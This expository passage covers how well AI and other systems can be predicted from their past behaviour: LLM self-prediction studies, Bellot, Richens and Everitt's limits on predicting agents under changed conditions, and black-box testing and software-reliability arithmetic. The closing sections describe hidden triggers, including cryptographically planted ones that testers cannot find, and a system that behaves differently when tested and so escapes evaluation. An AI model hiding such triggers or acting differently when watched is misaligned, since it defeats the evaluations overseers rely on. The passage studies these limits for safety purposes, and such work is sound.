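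Many of the decisions were equivalent. In one prompt, the rule was to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, the model could take a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. This bet gains points on average when the chance of disease is above 20 percent, so a model that maximizes its average payoff should accept it for the same patients it would screen.

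Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number *z* for each case could account for all 16 answers. They call this number the model's belief, and they leave open whether a language model really has beliefs. For each decision, they fitted a formula that turns *z* into the chance of a "yes":

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50 percent. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the model makes that decision. If *b* is 3 and *a* is 4.16, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 20 percent. It says yes about 8 percent of the time when *z* is 10 percent, and about 83 percent when *z* is 30 percent. With a larger *b*, the model would switch from no to yes more abruptly as *z* rises.

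For new cases, the researchers inferred *z* from one set of answers and predicted the others. They scored the predictions by concordance, which works like AUC but also applies to outputs other than yes or no. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the best models, a single stated probability was enough to keep over 90 percent of the improvement over guessing. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two of the fields and tested it on the third, or fitted it on some wordings of the decision and tested it on others.

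A model's belief in this sense can change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well.

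### Fifty questions after each answer

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) predicted whether a model's answer was correct. After each answer, they put about 50 yes-or-no questions to the model, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of a "yes" to each. They based the prediction on a weighted sum of these probabilities, and set the weights using other answers they knew to be right or wrong.

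The method worked much better for some models and tasks than for others. When Llama 3 70B answered factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, the formula predicted its correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a single question about confidence. For GPT-4o-mini on the same collection, both methods had an AUC of 0.68, and checking whether the model repeated its answer when asked again did slightly better (0.70). On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the formula scored only 0.54 for Llama 3 70B, which is close to guessing.

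The weights carried over fairly well to new material. For Llama 3 70B, weights from one collection of factual questions gave an AUC of 0.90 on a second, and weights from the second gave 0.79 on the first. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions about the answer with unrelated sentences, the model's reactions still carried some information about whether it had been right, though generally less. The formula therefore needs only some reliable difference between how the model responds after right answers and after wrong ones, whether or not the model describes itself truthfully.

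### Why the scores differ so much

The contrast is partly due to the scales, since guessing scores 0.5 on concordance and 0 on correlation, but it remains when both results are put on the same scale. For normally distributed quantities, a concordance of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, far above the 0.28 of the analyst who read a model's record.

The most important difference is probably how close the record is to the new case. Smolin and Wilder predicted a decision about a patient after seeing the model's other answers about the same patient. Sam and colleagues asked about the same answer whose correctness they wanted to predict. The analyst in *Strangers to Themselves* saw how the model had behaved in some conditions and had to predict how it would behave in others. That study's results support this explanation. The correlation between models' predictions of their own accuracy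 and their true accuracy was 0.06 when they were given only the name of an exam subject and 0.43 when they were given the questions. For predictions about giving in to a mistaken user, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.37.

Seeing the test items did not help everywhere, and the average was still only 0.24. In the airline test, a model that sees the customer's first message has to predict a long exchange in which the customer keeps pushing. Smolin and Wilder's models made one decision at a time and were given all the facts, and the researchers say other kinds of task remain to be tested. Their questions also gave a model no obvious reason to present itself favourably, whereas questions about lying or blackmail may.

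The two successful methods also fitted formulas to examples of each model's behaviour, so a model that always understated its probabilities could still be predictable. This fitting alone probably doesn't explain their success. Blandfort and Pawar let a formula learn whether each model's predictions were in the right direction and reverse them if they weren't. The change improved some predictions about giving in to a mistaken user, where certain models rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave in most. Averaged over the evaluations, it made most methods slightly worse.

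Much of what Smolin and Wilder's scores measure may also be common to most models. If a patient is 80 and has diabetes and high blood pressure, most capable models will probably give a high chance of kidney disease and recommend screening. One model's stated probability might then predict another model's decision almost as well as it predicts the first model's own. The study doesn't make this comparison, but its data would allow it, because all nine models answered the same prompts about the same cases. A researcher could infer the belief from one model's answers, use it to predict a second model's decisions, and measure how much accuracy drops.

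## Predicting a medical decision system under new conditions

The predictors in *Strangers to Themselves* worked from short, noisy records, so more data might have improved their scores, but sometimes more data can't help. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind describe an invented medical system that chooses between two treatments. The system's estimates of how well each treatment works are exactly right, and the observer has the same figures. Conditions then change, and both have information about the change, but the observer can no longer tell which treatment the system will choose.

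### Two internal models that fit one record

The system gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is in one of two states, *Z* = 0 or *Z* = 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which stand for everything else that matters, such as fitness. Nobody records a patient's type, so the observer knows only how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. Those frequencies come from these outcomes:

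| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0? | Recovers with treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Z* = 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | *Z* = 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | *Z* = 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | *Z* = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | *Z* = 0 | No | No |

Treatment 0 works for two out of five types, and treatment 1 works for three. While conditions stay the same, treatment 1 is the best choice, and the observer can safely predict that the system will choose it.

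Now every patient starts taking a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at *Z* = 1. Types 1 and 4 were in that state already, so their outcomes stay the same. Types 2, 3 and 5 always had *Z* = 0, and the record contains nothing about how they respond at *Z* = 1. What the system expects for them depends on its *internal model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules that gives an outcome for every patient, treatment and blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two internal models that both reproduce the whole table above. After the change, they give different outcomes:

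| Patient type | First model, treatment 0 | First model, treatment 1 | Second model, treatment 0 | Second model, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first model stays with treatment 1, and a system with the second switches to treatment 0. Data from another million patients under the old conditions would not help the observer, because both models give the same frequencies in those conditions.

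Most observers would probably guess treatment 1, because it has the better success rate overall and, among patients who already had *Z* = 1, it worked for everyone, while treatment 0 worked for half. This guess assumes that patients whose blood pressure is at *Z* = 1 because of a drug respond like those who had *Z* = 1 without it. Those who had it without the drug are types 1 and 4, who may differ from the other patients in unrecorded ways.

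Knowing what the second drug does would not be enough to predict the system's choice either, because the system acts on its internal model, which may be wrong about the new conditions. Suppose the first model is true and the system has the second. It will choose treatment 0, which its model predicts will succeed 80 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of patients will recover. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a simpler example of a harmless goal combined with a false belief, in which a pizza delivery drone sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

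### When an observer can rule out a treatment

Bellot and colleagues call a system *grounded* in a set of conditions if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the true probabilities under those conditions. They use "belief" to mean any probability that follows from the system's internal model. They treat the system as if it had beliefs, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and make no claim about how it works inside. The medical system is grounded in the old conditions, whichever of the two models it has.

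With only two treatments, weak predictability (ruling out at least one decision) is equivalent to strong predictability (ruling out all but one).

To rule out a treatment, the observer has to show that another one is better under every internal model that fits the record. The first step is to work out how well each treatment could do after the change. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits for problems of this kind. If *z* is the state that the change imposes on everyone, then

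share who had *z* and recovered ≤ success rate after the change ≤ 1 − share who had *z* and did not recover

The success rate is at its lower limit if none of the patients who were not in state *z* recover after the change, and at its upper limit if they all do. In the medical example, treatment 1 could have a success rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be better.

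The paper's first theorem turns this comparison into a test. Write *P*ₔ(*z*, *Y* = 1) for the share of patients on treatment *d* who had blood pressure *z* and recovered, and *P*ₔ(*z*, *Y* = 0) for the share who had blood pressure *z* and did not. When the system has no other information about individual patients, the observer can rule out treatment *d*\* if some other treatment *d* satisfies

*P*ₔ(*z*, *Y* = 1) + *P*ₔ\*(*z*, *Y* = 0) > 1

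This condition means that the worst case for *d* is better than the best case for *d*\*. In the medical example, to check whether treatment 0 can be ruled out, the observer adds 0.4 (treatment 1, recovered) and 0.2 (treatment 0, not recovered) and gets 0.6. For treatment 1, the sum is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. Both sums are below 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Subtracting 1 from each sum gives each treatment's smallest possible advantage over the other: −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 in the system's internal model therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without the record, it could lie between −1 and 1. The record narrows the range, but not enough to show which treatment is better there.

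Bellot and colleagues proved that whenever the test fails, there are internal models that fit the record perfectly but lead to different choices, so no other analysis of the same record could do better.

That result concerns guarantees, and an observer willing to assume more can still make a reasonable prediction. As an added illustration, suppose the observer knows the first table and considers every possible set of outcomes for types 2, 3 and 5 at *Z* = 1 equally likely. There are 64 such sets, since each of the three types either recovers or doesn't under each of two treatments. Treatment 1 does better in 42, treatment 0 in 7, and they tie in 15, so it would be sensible to predict treatment 1. But the figure of 42 in 64 depends on the assumption that all the sets are equally likely, which nothing in the record supports.

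### How familiar the new conditions must be

The test is easiest to pass when the state that the change imposes was already common. Some numbers that are not in the paper show how common it has to be. Suppose that among patients with blood pressure *z*, one treatment works for 80 percent and the other for 50 percent, and that a share *q* of patients had this blood pressure under either treatment. The observer can rule out the worse treatment if

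0.8*q* + 0.5*q* > 1

which means that *q* must be more than about 77 percent. If 90 percent of patients already had blood pressure *z*, the second drug changes the conditions for only one patient in ten, and those patients are too few to reverse a difference of 30 percentage points. At 70 percent, they could reverse it.

The general condition is that *q* must be greater than 1/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the difference between the two success rates among patients with blood pressure *z*:

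| Difference in success rates | Share of patients who must already have had *z* |
|---|---|
| 100 points | More than 50% |
| 50 points | More than 67% |
| 30 points | More than 77% |
| 10 points | More than 91% |

In the paper's example, the difference is 50 points, and only 40 percent of patients had *Z* = 1. In the first row of the table, one treatment always works at *z* and the other never does. Even then, an observer could not be sure which treatment the system would choose unless most patients already had *Z* = *z*.

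Predictions become harder if the system also bases its choice on another trait that the drug might alter, such as a fast heart rate. If 90 of 100 patients already had blood pressure *z*, and 9 of those 90 also had a fast heart rate, the other ten patients might all have a fast heart rate after the change, for a total of 19. With the same success rates as before, the better treatment might work for only 38 percent of the 19 and the worse one for as many as 76 percent. The observer can rule out the worse treatment for patients in general but not for this group, because so few of them are in the record.

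Records from several sets of conditions can help. Suppose a change will set both blood pressure and diet to fixed values. If 80 percent of patients already had the right blood pressure and 60 percent the right diet, and the two are unrelated, only 48 percent had both, which is too few to rule out a treatment with a 30-point disadvantage. But if the record also covers a clinic that put everyone on this diet, 80 percent of the patients there match the new conditions completely, which is enough if the system is grounded in the clinic's conditions and the success rates are the same there. Bellot and colleagues give the test for combining records this way in their second theorem, and prove that records from such partly changed conditions never widen the limits.

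### What the test takes for granted

The system described so far is ideal. It has an internal model, knows the exact effects of the treatments, always chooses the better one, and pursues a goal that the observer knows. The observer's record is also ideal. Real systems will fall short of this. Bellot and colleagues worked out what happens when some of the assumptions hold only approximately, and the table gives their results for the medical example. A figure above zero would rule out the other treatment.

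| What the observer can assume | Smallest advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything described so far | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's beliefs are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system's goal is only related to recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| *Z* = 1 becomes more common, but not universal | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

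In the second row, the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, so moving at most 10 percent of the total probability from some outcomes to others would correct them. The figures are estimates from random sampling and are slightly too optimistic. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9, because the system might underestimate both shares in the test by 0.1 when they are that large.

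A system may also fail to choose the better treatment when the difference is small. Bellot and colleagues use λ for the advantage a treatment must have before the system reliably prefers it. The sum in the test must then exceed 1 + λ. With success rates of 80 and 50 percent and λ = 0.1, the new state must already have applied to 85 percent of patients in the record, compared with 77 percent when λ = 0. With λ = 0.3, the test fails even if the new state applied to every patient.

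The third row concerns a system that has learned to pursue something other than recovery, such as its own idea of how a disease progresses. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when a patient in state *z* recovers, the system counts this as a success at least 90 percent of the time. The limits in the table follow from this assumption, but it could never rule out a treatment, even at 100 percent, because the system might also count patients who don't recover as successes. The worse treatment could then look perfect by the system's standard. The observer would also need to assume that the system usually counts patients who don't recover as failures. If it counted both groups correctly at least 90 percent of the time, the threshold of 77 percent in the earlier illustration would rise to about 85.

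The system may not even have an internal model. If it had only learned to repeat treatment 1, it would continue to do so after the change, and an observer who knew this could predict it perfectly. There are, however, theoretical reasons to expect internal models in more capable systems. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. This is consistent with the medical example, in which the observer knows what the system does under only one set of conditions and for one goal.

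The observer also needs to know the outcomes of both treatments. Treatment 1 is better under the old conditions, so a system that always chose it would leave no record of treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the system has tried every option, as it might while it is still learning. The test doesn't use the system's choices in any other way. Because a grounded system's beliefs match the real effects, a clinical trial of both treatments under the old conditions would give the observer the same information.

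Other limitations are harder to quantify. The internal models in the paper allow no feedback, such as a treatment that affects blood pressure, which then affects the next choice of treatment. They also don't cover a system that follows fixed rules, such as never choosing a treatment it classes as harmful, however well that treatment works on average. Bellot and colleagues point out that if the observer asks the system what it would do, its answer may not match its behaviour. The test also assumes that the observer knows every frequency exactly. A real record is finite, so the observer's estimates contain errors, and the record may not include a rare trigger.

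### When nobody knows what will change

In the original example, both the system and the observer have the information that the drug will set every patient's blood pressure to *Z* = 1. Often people know only that something will be different. For example, patients at a hospital in another region may have a different pattern of blood pressure, for reasons nobody has studied.

Bellot and colleagues' third theorem proves that if the system's only information is that blood pressure will change in some way, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. For example, the change might move every patient into the opposite state, from *Z* = 0 to *Z* = 1 or the reverse. The record doesn't show how any of these patients respond in their new state, so treatment 0 might work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, or the other way round. By contrast, when the second drug fixes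 everyone at *Z* = 1, at least types 1 and 4 stay as they were.

Partial information about the new patients makes the system more predictable. In another version of the example, the system moves from mostly young patients to older ones, and the share with *Z* = 1 rises from 40 to 90 percent. The system and the observer both have the new share but not the cause of the rise. For patients with *Z* = 1, the smallest possible advantage is −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. The method behind these figures is cautious, so it may fail to rule out a treatment that a better method could.

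Knowing how the variables affect one another can help more than having a longer record. Suppose the observer knows that, among patients of the same age, recovery doesn't depend on whether blood pressure is at *Z* = 1 naturally or because of a drug. The success rates of patients who already had *Z* = 1 then apply to everyone of that age. Since the drug can't change anyone's age, the observer can work out each treatment's overall success rate, and so which treatment is better, as long as the record includes patients with *Z* = 1 at every age. But this predicts the system's choice only if the system's internal model contains the same fact. Bellot and colleagues suggest that people could give the system such information so that it could update its model.

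### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether a system makes decisions that are unfair or harmful according to its own internal model. Both questions concern things that never happened, such as how a patient would have done as a member of another group or with the other treatment. The observer may be unable to answer these questions from the record, even if conditions stay the same.

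Bellot and colleagues adapted a standard definition of fairness from machine learning research. For patients in one group who receive a certain treatment, such as women, the *counterfactual fairness gap* is the success rate that the system's internal model gives for them if they had been men, minus the rate it gives for them as they are. A gap of zero counts as fair. If 70 percent of the women recover, the first rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The record never shows the same person as a member of the other group, and nothing else in it can narrow the range. Because the range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, an observer can never conclude that the system is unfair by this definition, or that it is close to fair.

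A second definition measures unfairness as the gap between groups when everything else about the patient is held fixed. Bellot and colleagues showed that the record limits this gap only weakly. Without a record, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of two units. For a kind of patient that makes up a tenth of the record, the range shrinks only to 1.9 units. The range always includes zero, so the record can't reveal unfairness under this definition either.

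The record contains more information about harm. By the definition in the paper, a treatment harms a patient who would have recovered with the other treatment but doesn't recover with this one. In the first table, treatment 1 harms type 3, or 20 percent of patients, and treatment 0 harms types 1 and 2, or 40 percent. An observer who doesn't know the types has only the success rates of 60 and 40 percent. The limits that Tian and Pearl derived for such cases are

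max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)

where *q* is the success rate of the treatment the patients receive and *p* is the success rate of the alternative. Treatment 1 therefore harms between 0 and 40 percent of patients, and treatment 0 between 20 and 60 percent. If the grounded system gave everyone treatment 0, the observer could conclude that, by the system's own internal model, this harmed at least one patient in five.

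The theorem on harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* contains a different formula, which gives limits for the share of patients who would recover whichever treatment they received. For treatment 1 in this example, both formulas happen to give 0 to 40 percent. But for two treatments that each cure 90 percent of patients, the theorem's formula puts the share harmed between 80 and 90 percent. By the paper's definition, only patients who don't recover can have been harmed, so the share can't be more than 10 percent.

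## Testing a sealed machine for a rare failure

A system's record can mislead an observer even when conditions never change, because it may not include a *trigger*, a rare input or circumstance that makes the system behave differently.

Imagine a sealed machine with ten keys, numbered 0 to 9, and a light. The light is green unless the last six digits typed match a secret code, say 471903, in which case it turns red until the next key press. A tester can press keys and watch the light but can't open the case. The tester wants to know whether any input will turn the light red.

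### What an experiment can rule out

Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician, worked out what such a tester can learn in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and together with the next input it determines the next state. The code machine needs seven states. Six have a green light and correspond to zero to five correct digits in a row. The seventh has a red light and corresponds to the complete code. A machine whose light is always green needs only one state.

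Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. This underdetermination affects even a machine as simple as this ten-key one. Every experiment ends, so the longest run of key presses without a restart has some length *k*. A machine with a secret code of *k* + 1 digits would have stayed green throughout.

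If a tester knows that the machine has at most *n* states, they can find out whether any sequence of keys turns the light red by trying every sequence of *n* − 1 presses, restarting the machine before each. The shortest sequence that turns the light red can't pass through the same state twice, because leaving out the presses in between would give a shorter one, so it has at most *n* − 1 presses. The table shows how long the full test takes at one sequence per second.

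| Most states the machine can have | Presses per sequence | Sequences to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 7 | 6 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 11 | 10 | 10 billion | 317 years |
| 21 | 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 trillion years |

Moore's own results are more general. He proved that if some experiment can tell two states of an *n*-state machine apart, one with at most *n* − 1 inputs can. He also proved that a single, extremely long experiment can identify an unknown machine among all those with *n* states, if the experimenter knows the possible inputs and outputs, the machine can get from any state to any other, and no two of its states behave identically.

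A record of tests without a failure can prove that a machine never fails only if there is a known limit on the number of states the machine can be in. Every real machine has such a limit, because a memory of *b* bits can be in at most 2*ᵇ* states. But 64 bits, enough to store eight letters, already allow about 18 billion billion states, so knowing the limit doesn't help a tester in practice.

Choosing the inputs helps in a different way. An observer who only watches customers use the machine may never see anyone enter the code, but a tester can work through the codes in order and finish after a million. Choosing would help far more if the machine gave partial clues, such as a click after each correct digit. The tester could then find the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 tries. But the light is the only output, and it looks the same after five correct digits as after none.

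Restarting the machine between attempts matters when a wrong input does lasting damage. On the machine described here it doesn't, so the tester can save time by overlapping the attempts. A sequence of 1,000,005 digits can contain all million six-digit codes, whereas entering each code separately takes six million presses. But if one wrong digit disabled the code until the next restart, a tester who didn't restart after the first wrong guess would see only a green light from then on, even after entering the right code.

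Moore described a machine with four states in which any first input destroys some of the information about where the machine started. An experimenter with several copies in the same state can try a different input on each, but one with a single copy can't determine the starting state. Later methods can learn some machines without restarting them by using *homing sequences*, which are inputs whose outputs reveal what state the machine has reached. These methods still can't return a machine to a state it can no longer reach.

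### Learning a machine by asking questions

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner can identify a finite-state machine exactly, without trying every sequence, if it can ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks what the machine does with one sequence, which a tester can answer by typing it in. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete description of the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, a teacher has to supply a counterexample, a sequence for which the description gives the wrong output.

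Angluin's learner assumes that two sequences lead to the same state until it finds an ending that produces different outputs when added to each. On the code machine, its first few trials all give a green light, so it proposes a machine that is always green. The teacher replies with the counterexample 471903. The learner then tries adding endings to the opening digits of that sequence. Adding 3 turns the light red after 47190 but not after 4719, so these two lead to different states. Adding 03 turns it red after 4719 but not after 471, and so on. After about 400 trials, the learner has found all seven states, and its second proposal is correct. In general, the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

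The teacher's one reply supplied almost all the information the learner needed, and the teacher had to know the code to give it. A learner who can only type in sequences may have to try all million codes, because each failed attempt rules out just one. Counterexamples alone aren't enough for fast learning either. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that a learner who can ask only equivalence queries can't identify every finite-state machine in polynomial time.

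In an equivalence query, a learner asks a teacher whether a proposed rule is correct and gets a counterexample if it isn't. Nobody who tests a sealed machine has such a teacher, but they can check the rule against random inputs. Angluin compared the two methods in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). If the rule passes enough random checks, the learner can be confident that it is right about most inputs drawn the same way, but it may still be wrong about a rare one. If a machine shows green for every six-digit entry except one, the rule "always green" is right about 999,999 of the million possible entries, so a thousand random checks will probably miss the exception.

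### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a failure has probability *e* on each random test, and the tests are independent. The chance of missing it in *m* tests is

(1 − *e*)*ᵐ*

A tester can turn a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the rate *e* at which the chance of *m* clean tests is 5 percent. For large *m*, this is about 3/*m*. After ten thousand clean tests, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. But a random six-digit entry has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the code, so ten thousand of them have only a 1 percent chance of including it.

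| Random tests, all clean | Limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that this many tests would hit the code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 95% |

The two figures for ten thousand tests are compatible because the code's failure rate of 0.0001 percent is 300 times lower than the limit. The tester has learned that failures are uncommon, but has learned almost nothing about whether the machine has a code. If half of all such machines have one, ten thousand clean tests lower the chance that this machine does from 50 percent to 49.75 percent.

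The "95 percent" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, at most 5 percent of testers would see no failures. It isn't the chance that this machine's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how common bad machines are.

Random tests can repeat codes, so a tester needs three million of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the code. A tester who never repeats a code needs 950,000. But random testing doesn't require the tester to know how long the code is, or even that a code is the danger. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If one customer in a hundred has been told the code and enters it, the light will turn red ten thousand times as often as in the tests.

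### Why testing can't certify aircraft software

Engineers face this arithmetic when a failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies it to systems such as flight controls, for which the required chance of failure can be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start. Its failures look random because nobody can predict when an input from the environment will expose a fault.

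A program that handles ten inputs per second will handle 360,000 during a ten-hour flight. The chance of failure on each input must then be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that barely meets the requirement will run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once on different inputs would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

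Slower systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check whether each output was correct. The red light makes that check easy on the code machine, but for a flight computer, working out the right answer may take longer than running the program.

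Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

chance of no failure in the next *s* hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50 percent. To show that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight is no more than one in a billion, the tester needs ten billion failure-free hours. A tester who was already convinced that the program was nearly perfect could claim more after fewer hours, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier conviction, which would need its own evidence. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that people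 can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

Testing would still take impractically long if engineers fixed each fault as it appeared and extrapolated from how fast the program improved. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on 0.08 percent after five faults were fixed. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

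The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the voting system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, though, the chance of failure in one hour could be as high as 0.5 percent. (Butler and Finelli give a looser limit of about 1 percent.)

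Programmers seem to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Those programs failed often enough for a test to reveal joint failures, but no feasible experiment could establish that more reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

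### What engineers use besides tests

Engineers can't confirm such low failure rates by testing, so they look inside the machine. Anyone who read the code machine's program would soon find an instruction that compares the last six digits with 471903. Even without understanding the program, a tester could use a tool that records which instructions have run. After ten thousand ordinary tests, the instruction that turns the light red would probably stand out because it had never run. This wouldn't work for a neural network, which has no separate instruction for each thing it does.

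Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. Such a proof covers inputs nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show that the specification is right or that the hardware will work. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. They also argue that calculating reliability requires a design with few interacting parts, whose failures are simple to describe.

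Safety standards reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements such as how fast developers find defects, because its authors did not trust the results of the available methods.

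No experiment can compare proof with voting at failure rates this low, so the choice between them has to rest on reasoning or extrapolation. Butler and Finelli did not claim that proof had outperformed voting. Another option is to make failure less harmful. If a mechanical cover keeps the red light from setting off anything dangerous, the tester no longer has to show that the light will never come on.

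### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Few systems have a secret code, but many meet conditions in use that were rare in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. An owner in a snowy region will drive in snow on nearly every trip, so the test results can mislead even if the car doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary driving. More tests would eventually reveal the problem because snow does occur in them, whereas a longer record could not help with the changes of condition in the medical example.

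Srivastava's preprint tries to prove how wrong a tester must be in such cases. Let *e* be the share of test inputs that are triggers, as before, and *u* their share in use. Suppose a trigger always causes a failure and nothing else does. The tester doesn't know whether the system has a trigger, and estimates its failure rate in use from *m* random tests. Srivastava's first theorem then implies that, for at least one of the two possibilities,

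average error of the estimate ≥ (*u*/4) × (1 − *e*)*ᵐ*

If half the people who use the code machine enter the code, then *u* is 0.5. If *e* is one in a million and the tester runs ten thousand tests, the average error is at least 12 percentage points. The proof is sound, but it could have given a limit twice as high, because a tester who sees only green can't tell a machine that never fails from one that fails half the time. The best compromise is to estimate a failure rate of about 25 percent, which is about 25 points off for either machine.

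The second theorem covers testers who choose their inputs. It also assumes that the trigger is placed at random, so that every input a tester might choose is equally likely to set it off. Srivastava concludes that the tester's average error must be at least (*e*/4) × (1 − *me*). But if the system only ever receives a hundred different inputs in use, a tester who tries all of them will know its failure rate exactly, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The argument works if the inputs in use are too varied for *m* tests to cover. Even then, the minimum error is tiny, because a trigger placed at random is as rare in use as in tests. For the code machine, the minimum would be one in four million.

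Srivastava uses cryptography to get a trigger that is common in use but that testers who choose their inputs can't find. The third theorem assumes that people with a secret key can produce such a trigger and that finding one without the key is practically impossible. The standard assumption behind the proof guarantees only that a typical problem is hard to solve without the key, and some schemes have easy cases that anyone can guess. For example, RSA, a widely used encryption method, turns the number 1 into 1 under every key. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption about which cases a tester can guess.

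Two smaller results also need correcting. For a trigger that appears in one test in a thousand, Srivastava calculates that a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires 2,996 tests. The proof shows only that 2,996 are enough, and 2,995 would do. The other error is more serious. Srivastava gives a formula for testers who use a probe on the system's internal activity to guess whether an input is a trigger. The formula is supposed to correct for the probe's mistakes, but its proof contains an algebraic error. If the probe correctly classifies 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of other inputs, and one input in ten is a trigger, the true failure rate is 10 percent, but the formula gives 1.2 percent, however large the sample.

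The first theorem, which applies to the car in the snow, doesn't depend on any of this, but it assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from the usual test conditions. A tester who thinks of snow can drive in it, and if the car often fails there, a few trips will be enough to find out. As in Wason's number task, the hard part is thinking of the condition to try.

### Systems that respond to being tested

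A tester usually assumes that a system treats an input the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If the system instead behaves differently when tested, and fails only in ordinary use, then ordinary use is the trigger. The trigger is absent from every test and present in all ordinary use, so *e* is 0 and *u* is 1. The chance of missing the failure is (1 − 0)*ᵐ*, which is 1 for any number of tests. Running more tests therefore gives no more evidence about how the system behaves in ordinary use.

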